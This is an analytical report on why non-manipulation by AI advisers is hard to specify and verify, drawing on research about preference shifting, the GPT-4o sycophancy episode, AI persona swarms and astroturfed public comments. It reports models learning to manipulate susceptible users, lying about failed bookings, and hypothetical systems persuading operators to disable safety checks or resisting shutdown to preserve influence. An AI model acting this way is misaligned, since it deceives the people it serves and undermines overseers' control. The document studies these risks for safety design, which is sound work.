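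Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of side effect in a simulated recommender system, where users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Their objective slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to making a user type out a command before deleting files, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker.

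Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions might be fairly stable because people hear from many sides. That reason applies less to an operator who reads one adviser all night. They also say that proving stability is an open problem. For the adviser, it would require modelling how people react to text, which the method had seemed to avoid.

### Penalising changes in taste

Another approach penalises the change itself, whether or not the system had any reason to cause it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item the user picks as another list, xₜ. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's engagement with the item, uₜ·xₜ. They then measure how far preferences have moved from a course that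 the designers trust:

distance = Σ over t of E[ uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ ]

uˢᵃᶠᵉ stands for the trusted preferences. If a customer's engagement with a story about solar fires is 8, and it would have been 3 with the trusted preferences, that story adds 5 to the distance.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because people change their minds all the time for good reasons. The other is how those preferences would have developed without the system. They approximate this with a recommender that picks items at random, since nobody has data on people who can see everything and choose freely.

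They tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were more predictable under some preferences than others, so a recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences. The penalised version was rewarded for engagement as judged by the user's current preferences and by both baselines. The table shows average total engagement for the items each recommender led users to pick, as judged by each set of preferences.

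| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Ordinary, looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Penalised, plans ahead | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender that planned ahead did best with the users whose preferences it had changed, and it gave them things they would have slightly disliked at the start. The penalty removed most of this effect, but engagement fell by about 30%. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the researchers evaluated the system with the same measures they had trained it on.

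In practice a company would have to estimate preferences from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues trained and graded recommenders with a model learned from past clicks. The model still ranked the penalised recommender above the ordinary one, but it gave the ordinary one a combined score of 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Training can still work despite such an error if the ranking is right. But a safety specification with a fixed limit needs accurate scores, because otherwise a system well over the limit might appear to be under it.

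### Which version of the person should decide

The choice of baseline can reverse the verdict even when nobody makes an error. Suppose the electricity company runs a scheme that turns down people's heating for an hour when demand is high. A customer will join if the adviser sends them a year of notes recommending the scheme, but not if the adviser sends nothing. Staying out has a value of zero, and the value of joining depends on whose wishes the company uses.

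| Wishes used to judge | Value of joining | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, when the customer hates anyone touching the thermostat | −2 | Send nothing |
| After a year without notes, when the neighbours have joined and like it | +1 | Send the notes |
| On reflection, knowing that the scheme saves £15 a year | −1 | Send nothing |
| After a year of notes, when the customer is proud to help the grid | +3 | Send the notes |

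The company could know all these numbers exactly and still not know what to do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. In the usual model of a learning agent, one fixed reward function scores every outcome. In the paper's model, the person has a *cognitive state* θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

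Their main example is Bob, who at first doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The first one is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth +100. If the system adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at the time, H steps of conspiracy theories are worth

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

which is positive from the third step. The researchers also prove a more general result for people who have two possible sets of preferences and can't go back after switching. If the second set allows a higher average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the switch.

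Making a system plan less far ahead does not reliably prevent manipulation. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses trust later, so a system that considers only the short term will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

Judging by initial wishes would protect Bob only if he started using the system before he believed in conspiracies; otherwise, it would keep him as he is. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him to write and keeps him writing even after he comes to hate life as a poet. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change.

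Using the wishes people would have had without the AI system as the standard allows for growth, but it rules out helping anyone grow in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. Those wishes also aren't necessarily better than ones the system influenced, since the neighbours may have joined the heating scheme because of a pushy salesman. If the company instead uses what the customer would want on reflection, someone has to decide what that is, and that person's own views are likely to influence the decision.

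Another option comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* discusses. He argues that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and future selves. If the customer's initial wishes and their wishes after the notes count equally, joining is worth (−2 + 3) / 2 = 0.5, so the adviser sends the notes. The adviser holds them back only if the initial wishes get more than 60% of the weight. Giving the later wishes any weight is a problem because the notes created them, and stronger notes might have made the customer value joining at +10.

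Carroll and colleagues propose one way to avoid choosing between selves. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by a person in state θ. Every version of the person that the system could bring about has a veto. The notes about heating fail, because the customer's initial self objects. A transformer warning should pass, since any ordinary operator would rather have it. The request to switch off the check fails, because the operator who trusts the check objects. That is the best result so far in the operator test, as it separates a useful message from a dangerous one.

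A drawback of this rule is that it can block honest messages. It gives a veto to every version of the operator that the system could produce, and these versions can differ in their beliefs. One who trusts the check would also veto honest evidence that it is faulty. If the adviser could talk an operator into hating interruptions, that hypothetical operator could veto the transformer warnings too. The rule therefore allows a more persuasive adviser to do less, whereas the measure of reversibility rated such an adviser's messages as safer. Restricting more persuasive advisers more tightly seems right, but a very persuasive one might have to stay silent.

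Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either allows unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use. In Bob's case, the rule with vetoes permits only doing nothing. They see a hard trade-off between acting only where every version of a person agrees and making disputable judgments about which influence is acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat people who change.

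Their observation about stories matters most for a verifier. If Bob were a patient who hated his physiotherapy exercises at first and was later glad of them, the numbers could be the same, but most people would want the system to encourage him. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine the right objective. A proof checker has only that structure, so a person has to decide beforehand which changes are legitimate. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that this requires knowing why someone's moral preferences changed. A person who answers later questions differently may have stopped weighing all the information, or may have worked out what they think.

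### What models learn from users' approval

Companies already train language models partly on what users like, and this can reward a model for changing or exploiting the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In another, they wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The remaining settings involved advice on risky decisions and questions about politics.

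When all the users gave good ratings for bad behaviour, the model learned to behave badly within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and told people that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from background details in the conversation. It encouraged them and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Among the grid company's two million customers, 2% would be 40,000 people, but an auditor who averaged over all customers would see very little sign of the harm.

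The safeguards did poorly:

- The researchers mixed standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it did improve the model's scores on safety tests.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
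- Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model.

The booking result suggests that rules banning particular tactics may not work well. The model's reward still depended on the customer not noticing the error, so when one tactic was blocked, the model found a subtler one.

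This was an experiment with small models, and the researchers wrote the susceptible user characters themselves. Later work with real people supports parts of it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Llama model to earn the "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot can leave. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more Love reactions but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Its tone became bubblier, and training too hard on these reactions produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The model that predicted the reactions also tended to give justified refusals lower scores. None of this is targeted manipulation, although Han and colleagues didn't report looking for it.

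People seem to reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In experiments with 1,604 people, some discussing a real conflict from their own lives, participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. Sharma and colleagues, who studied conversations with Claude, also tested a model that scores answers during training. Its developers had trained it to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering answer.

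How the preference turns into behaviour is less certain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most earlier evidence was observational and didn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training algorithm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

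The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, but none of them tested specifically for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The user trial had much the same weakness as the training, since both relied on whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when its test results are good.

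The episode confirms that approval can push a widely used model towards pleasing people at their expense. It is weaker evidence for Williams and colleagues' more alarming finding, that a model can learn to single out susceptible users, because OpenAI doesn't report that its model did this. The flattery was also obvious enough that OpenAI recognised it within days. A model that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in use much longer.

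One of OpenAI's announced fixes is also doubtful. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people later regret, as it does with clickbait, but not with influence that makes people content. Carroll and colleagues imagine an assistant that Alice has asked to keep her from unhealthy food. Soothing her worries about health satisfies her more in the long run than nagging her, so the assistant soothes them, and she ends up truly satisfied with a diet she once wanted to avoid.

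### Protecting people's power instead of their wishes

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from such cases that a system can satisfy people's expressed preferences whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want. Perhaps a specification should protect that agency directly.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even AI systems that try to do what people intend will tend to change those intentions, because that can be the simplest way to make intentions match results. In their simulations, an AI system could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. They want designers to measure the effect on long-term agency separately from everything else the system optimises. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to do the measuring.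 That would put an AI adviser, or another system like it, in charge of judging whether the operator is still in control.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a more precise version, in which power means being able to reach many different goals. For each goal g that a person might have, C(g) is the probability that they would attain it, reduced a little for delay. The person's power in bits is

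I = log₂ Σ over g of C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that a few reliable options count for more than many doubtful ones. The researchers suggest 2. Suppose the only goals are to have the check on and to have it off. An operator who can do either has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If the adviser locks the switch, the operator has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

The formula for everybody together is

P = −log₂ Σ over people of 2^(−ξI)

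where a larger ξ protects the weakest more. If ξ is 10, taking away one person's last bit of choice can't be offset by giving unlimited power to 1,023 others who had one bit each. To protect one customer against the interests of two million, ξ would have to be about 21.

Counting everybody is important because an assistant that learns to help one user can leave a bystander with actions that all lead to the same result, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows. For the grid, the bystanders are the people of the city.

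The full objective adds up P over the future, with extra weight on periods when people have little power and on uncertain prospects. The system then favours actions that score well but doesn't always take the top one, in case the score leaves something out. Heitzig and Potham show that in simple cases such a system would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible and avoid giving people more options than they can handle.

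The measure would register some deception as a loss of power. For example, a third goal could be keeping the city supplied tonight, which a well-informed operator achieves 99% of the time. If a lie about the check lowers this to 90%, the operator's power falls from about 1.58 bits to 1.49.

The story about the dead patient is different because it changes what the operator wants. The formula covers every goal the operator might have, regardless of which one they actually have, so their power stays the same. The model also predicts each person's effect on others by averaging over all their possible goals, so it doesn't predict a blackout when the operator's wishes change. A system with this objective has nothing to gain from changing people's wishes, much like one with a path-specific objective, but it also has no reason to avoid changing them.

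Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system could learn which goals people actually have and give those more weight. This would make the system more useful, but it would also seem to bring back the original problem, because the system could then raise its score by getting people to want things that are easy to attain.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might deliberately mislead people. Suppose the grid will fail on a cold evening unless most households turn down their heating, and each household will do so only if it thinks the others have. By falsely announcing that most people have already done it, the system could prevent a blackout and leave everybody with more power to pursue their goals. Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the system for giving people wrong beliefs about each other's behaviour, but they say it isn't clear that such effects are undesirable, since they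 happen only when they increase people's power overall. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists the same side effect.

A specification could use the measure as a limit, for example by requiring that people's long-term power never fall below its starting level. Heitzig and Potham mention this possibility but warn that the limit might be impossible to satisfy. The limit would also depend on the system's model of human behaviour, and they worry that this model could involve "wishful thinking", such as assuming that people will react well to whatever the system does.

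Heitzig and Potham's system would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because losing its help would permanently reduce their power. It might even refuse a pause if people depended on it too much. The adviser would have its strongest reason to stay switched on after it had scheduled the grid for several years and the engineers had forgotten how. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it has a small chance of breaking down and behaving randomly, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

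## Influence on institutions through many small messages

Rules about influencing what people want or believe protect each person individually. But an election or a regulator's decision depends on many people, so changes too small to matter to any one of them can together still decide the outcome.

Suppose the grid adviser's specification says that a year of notes on electricity bills may raise a customer's chance of voting against new solar connections by at most half a percentage point. At that limit, 199 customers in 200 would vote as they would have anyway, but with two million customers, the rule permits 10,000 changed votes. If everyone votes and the two sides were tied beforehand, the opponents of new connections win by 20,000. The verifier could check the rule for every customer and find no violations.

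Small effects add up like this only if they point the same way. If 10,000 customers changed their votes in random directions, the changes would nearly cancel, and typically only about 100 more would go one way than the other. Advice from a thousand engineers with different opinions might partly cancel in the same way, but a single adviser that writes to everybody may slant all its notes in one direction.

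The obvious remedy is to set a limit for the total and divide it by the number of readers. To keep the total below 100 changed votes, the company would have to keep each customer's change below 0.005 percentage points. It would then need a way to tell whether the adviser had stayed within that limit.

### How many people it takes to detect a small shift

The company could withhold the notes from a random group of customers and ask both groups how they intend to vote. The number of people it needs in each group is

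n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares opposed to solar without and with the notes. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. For a shift from 50% to 50.5%,

n ≈ 7.85 × 0.499975 / 0.000025 ≈ 157,000

| Shift, in percentage points | Changed votes among two million | People needed in each group |
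|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 157,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 3.9 million |
| 0.005 | 100 | 1.6 billion |

The company has enough customers to detect the half-point shift, if 314,000 of them will answer honestly. A town of 40,000 voters has too few people to detect it, but the same shift there would change 200 votes and overturn any majority below 400. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points. A limit strict enough to protect a close vote is therefore much too strict for anyone to test.

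### The gas heater vote in Southern California

Officials also respond to how many people write to them. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles County and two other neighbouring counties. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have added fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters, and set sales targets for electric models. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

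*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots campaigns. An item on the board's agenda usually attracts fewer than five comments. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about one in 25 let their name be used, which doesn't seem impossible for a real campaign.

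The agency's staff were suspicious. They examined the emails' language and metadata and then contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Only five replied. Two said they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it.

Three denials in five replies are very weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who would deny writing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because somebody surprised by the question may be more likely to answer it. The agency said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion. Later accounts were less careful. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) quotes a letter in which a coalition of Californian cities and counties wrote that "many" senders had been unaware of the messages. An opinion article in the Los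 Angeles Times, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), treats the whole campaign as fake.

It isn't certain that AI wrote the emails. Clevinger says AI didn't write the letters in this campaign, though other CiviClick campaigns use it, and suggests that the three senders may have forgotten. He didn't explain how the company produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements. Klink didn't say who paid for the emails. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the gas utility SoCalGas, and Canary Media reports that the utility and its allies had also encouraged mayors to testify and write letters against the rules. That shows a motive but doesn't establish who paid.

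People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But there were other reasons to vote no. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the rules passed, and some board members cited the threat, according to LAist. In *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), board members from Orange County credited the more than 250 people who spoke out against the rules. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, but a single decision has no control group, so nobody is likely to find out whether the emails made the difference.

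A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people said they hadn't written letters sent in their names through another platform, Speak4. The business group behind that campaign also denied using AI (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment*, 2026). Chevron had given the group $150,000 (Green, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, 2026).

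Campaigners faked public comments before they had modern language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies, which supported repeal, produced about 8.5 million, and a college student who opposed it produced 7.7 million with simple software and invented names. The commission repealed the rule, as it had proposed before the comments arrived.

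The grid adviser could have a similar effect without faking anything. In a file of opposing comments that South Coast AQMD (2025) published, one person objects that the grid can't handle more load. If 10,000 customers got that idea from a year of notes on their electricity bills, they might write to the regulator themselves. Every comment would be sincere, and every sender would confirm having written it.

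### Groups of AI personas

CiviClick's emails carried the names of real people, but an AI system could also invent the people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal with little human oversight. Detectors caught older networks of fake accounts because the accounts posted similar things at similar times. Each account in a swarm could have its own style and timetable, and adapt to how people respond.

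Their main worry is *synthetic consensus*, a false impression that many independent people agree. Considering what others think is usually sensible, because many judgments together are more reliable than one. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 are the same AI system under different names and always agree, the majority is right only 60% of the time but looks just as convincing.

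So far there is more evidence that such groups of AI agents are possible than that they work. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents promoting a political candidate reproduced the coordination patterns of real influence campaigns without human direction, but only in a simulated social network. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely used, and distinguishes them from fake personas that people still direct.

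From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the accounts' messages, notes that Reddit banned all the accounts and called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

Russia's human-run campaign of fake Twitter accounts in 2016 gives some reason to doubt this kind of influence. Just 1% of users saw 70% of the content from the Internet Research Agency's accounts, and Schroeder and colleagues report no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. However, a half-point effect would have been very hard to detect.

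A grid adviser that may say only true things couldn't pose as a private citizen. But suppose fifty electricity companies use advisers built on the same model, and each adviser sends the regulator an accurate report that emphasises what spare capacity costs. The advisers write openly for their own companies and don't coordinate, but to the regulator, fifty companies appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

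### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole institutions could, in much the same way, drift away from what people want. Ammann, one of its co-authors, wrote the second thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because institutions can't function without them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI systems did most of the work, every government and company could come to depend less on people in the same way. Competition would push them to make the change, because those that kept people in charge would be slower and more expensive. Companies that grew rich this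 way could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would speed up the change elsewhere.

No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues say the drift can occur while each system follows its own local specification, which makes it a serious problem for guaranteed-safe AI. For example, the regulator might buy an AI system to read the adviser's increasingly long reports, then stop replacing the engineers who retire. Fewer students might train for the job because they expect AI to do it. After fifteen years, officials might still sign every ruling but be unable to work out a different one, even though the verifier had correctly approved every report.

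Tom Davidson doubts that this is a separate danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people who lost their wages could still own capital, have AI systems invest it, and tax what those systems earned. A few people might end up with nearly everything, but humanity as a whole would not lose control. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI assistants where things were heading, and there are few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that everybody losing power, even though AI systems do what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He adds that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI systems could improve them.

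This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose power. It is less reassuring for the grid's two million customers, because they aren't among the few dozen leaders. Power could also become concentrated without anyone being injured, so the injury specification would miss that too.

Davidson's argument about culture seems weaker. He thinks people with money will decide what AI systems produce, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish. But culture also shapes what people want to buy, so a system that produces most of it could influence the demand that is supposed to control it. Formal authority may not be enough to keep control either. The British government acts in the King's name, though the King decides almost nothing it does. But British kings lost much of their power through war and the threat of revolution, so their history is poor evidence that power can be lost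 peacefully.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that corrects them, in which people notice changes they dislike, organise, and fight back. The gas heater affair partly supports him. Journalists exposed the campaign within nine months of the vote, and California had a new law within sixteen. However, Klink had advertised his success, which made the campaign much easier to investigate. Journalists would have no comparable scandal to expose if a regulator slowly came to rely on accurate reports.

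### Limits on total reach

Limiting how many readers one AI system can reach doesn't protect a vote if fifty systems write about the same subject. Someone would have to count the readers across all of them, and no single company's verifier has access to that total.

California's new law, SB 1159, contains a rough limit of this kind. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), it protects people who use AI to write to public agencies if the volume and frequency of their messages are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a person. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that campaigners legitimately send agencies thousands or even millions of comments, and the First Amendment Coalition worried about researchers who send similar records requests to many agencies. A strict limit would also block many petitions, since their purpose is to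 show how many people agree.

The British service Objector, which helps residents write objections to planning applications within minutes, is a harder case. Each resident may be sincere and have a good point, but experts warn that their combined objections could bring the planning system to a halt. A limit on the total number of objections would turn away some residents who had done nothing wrong.

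### Disclosure of AI authorship

A rule that the adviser must label everything it writes is much easier to verify, because a program can check each message for the label. SB 1159 doesn't require labels in general, but it forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency, which covers invented citizens. If Clevinger is right that AI didn't write the Southern California emails, the ban might not have covered them, even if some were forged.

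Labels could also hurt people with a legitimate reason to use AI. If officials ignore labelled messages, they will ignore some people who use AI because they are disabled or writing in a second language. Unlabelled AI messages are also difficult to find. Californians may comment at local public meetings under an alias, and Oakland Privacy argued that officials could hardly check for AI accurately without invading people's privacy.

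Schroeder and colleagues prefer to look for accounts that coordinate suspiciously, because this doesn't require anyone to judge what is true. They admit that real grassroots campaigns also come in sudden bursts, and that AI swarms could learn to imitate them. A strict detector would therefore sometimes silence a real protest.

None of this affects the adviser much. Customers and the regulator already know who wrote the notes and reports, and voters in the persuasion trials changed their minds even though they knew the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

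### An institution's own boundary

A boundary drawn around the regulator, as with the operator, doesn't count a report that arrives through the proper channel as a violation. But the regulator could set a stricter boundary itself by deciding what may influence its rulings. It could, for example, consider each argument once and ignore how many people sent it:

ruling(S plus a copy of any message in S) = ruling(S)

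S is the collection of messages the regulator has received. Under this rule, 20,000 identical emails have the same effect as one. An AI system could get around the rule by rewording each email, so somebody would have to judge which messages make the same argument.

The rule also discards useful information. If 20,000 families can't afford a new heater, elected board members ought to care about that number. The regulator could instead count only people whose identity it has checked. The South Coast agency has considered verifying that senders are human, and its Bay Area counterpart may replace emailed comments with a form on its website. Identity checks would exclude some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and would still count people whom the adviser's notes had persuaded.

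The adviser's quarterly reports would pass all of these checks, because they come from a known author and make an argument the regulator needs to hear. A boundary that excluded them would have to ban lobbying by the companies the regulator supervises, and would deprive the regulator of much of its information about the grid. A more practical rule would require the regulator to keep enough engineers to check the reports and to commission its own study before changing the reserve. Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest requiring AI output to be understandable enough that people can still manage institutions for themselves. But the engineers would cost money every year, and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe would make them an obvious target for cuts.

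## Why non-manipulation is hard to verify

Engineers at the regulator could check the adviser's reports after reading them, but a verifier has to approve a report before anybody reads it. Suppose the adviser's report to the operator at the start of a night shift warns that transformer seven is running hot and mentions that the contingency check disconnected a healthy line the night before. Both statements are true, but the remark about the check might be a good reason to call an engineer, or it might be a small step towards getting the operator to switch the check off. The electricity company wants proof that the report doesn't manipulate the operator.

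### A model of the reader

The verifier needs a model of what the operator might do after reading the report. The most cautious choice is a nondeterministic model, which requires the proof to hold for every behaviour in a set. People can inspect a model like this, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

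The trouble starts if the set includes every possible behaviour. Assume again that switching off the check adds 10⁻³ to the probability of injury, ten times the limit. The result then depends on how the company words the limit:

- If the limit applies to the total risk, the worst operator switches off the check after any report, and also after no report. The verifier rejects everything, including silence.
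- If the limit applies to the risk that the report adds, and the operator may behave differently with and without it, the worst operator switches off the check only after reading. Every report adds 10⁻³ and fails.
- If the operator has to behave the same way with and without the report, every report adds zero and passes, even the countdown at four in the morning.

The verdict is the same whatever words the report contains. For the verdict to differ between messages, the model must include an assumption about how words affect people, which means allowing a smaller set of behaviours.

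Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains how a model can be cautious without allowing everything. It might include the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. The claim is vague but can still be true, which may be enough for a proof. A similar claim might be that no ordinary report raises the chance of the operator switching off the check by more than one percentage point. The report would then add at most 10⁻⁵ to the probability of injury and pass easily. But someone has to show that the claim holds for every ordinary report, hour and operator, whereas the persuasion trials measured averages.

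Ammann's most persuasive example of a cautious model is a check that a virus can't infect people. She argues that it is enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and model whether any pair would let the virus in, without simulating a human body. This check would also block some helpful gene therapies. It works because infection requires a small physical step that biologists can describe. Reading has no comparable step at which a harmful sentence behaves differently from a useful one. The effect of either sentence depends on what the operator remembers, wants and fears.

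The company could instead fit a statistical model to records of how operators responded to earlier reports. Small errors then accumulate. If the model is wrong with probability one in a thousand at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ gives an assurance after 1,000 steps of only

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each report counts as one step and the adviser sends ten a day, the assurance falls to 37% in 100 days. Keeping it at 99% over the same period would require the model to be wrong about no more than one report in 100,000. A modeller who can't tell whether the operator's chance of complying is 2% or 20% falls far short of that accuracy.

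Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining strong models of machinery with weaker models of people. This is sensible when an AI produces a schedule, but it hardly helps when the AI writes a report, because the report's effects depend on the operator who reads it. Even if the model of the power lines were wrong only once in a million steps, a model of the operator that was wrong once in a thousand would leave about a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps without an error, assuming errors are independent.

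Crowds may be easier to model than individuals because, as Ammann notes, the law of large numbers can smooth out their differences. If each of two million customers independently had a 1% chance of changing their mind about solar panels, the total would almost always be within a few hundred of 20,000. The customers' overall response to the notes on their bills would then be easier to predict than the operator's behavior, provided that the 1% estimate was right and the customers didn't talk to each other.

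Non-manipulation is hard to verify because the verifier needs a limit that holds for every message an AI adviser could send. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world is not too complicated to model, because the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, and a system can do that only if the world is predictable enough for somebody to model. Applied to speech, this implies that an operator's reactions are predictable if an adviser can reliably talk the operator into anything. But an adviser can manipulate an operator without being reliable, since it needs only one message to work and can keep trying. In the petition trials, for example, chatbots won many extra signatures although most people still refused them.

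### Beliefs behind the behaviour

Many definitions of deception and manipulation refer to what somebody believes, and nobody can observe that directly. Suppose the operator switches off the check whenever

p × a > (1 − p) × b

Here p is the probability the operator assigns to the check being faulty, a is how much they would mind leaving a faulty check on, and b is how much they would mind losing a working one. An operator who puts p at 0.8 and minds both mistakes equally switches the check off, because 0.8 is more than 0.2. An operator who puts p at 0.2 but minds leaving a faulty check on five times as much as losing a working one also switches it off, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8.

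If the check works, the operator at 0.8 is badly misinformed and the operator at 0.2 is fairly well informed. A rule against deception should treat their cases differently, but the control-room log is the same for both. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in learning what people want, since most kinds of data aren't enough to identify a person's underlying preferences.

If the company asked the operator, the question might make them reconsider, and an operator whom the adviser had misled would sincerely answer that the check was faulty. The answer would also come too late for a verifier that has to decide before the operator reads anything.

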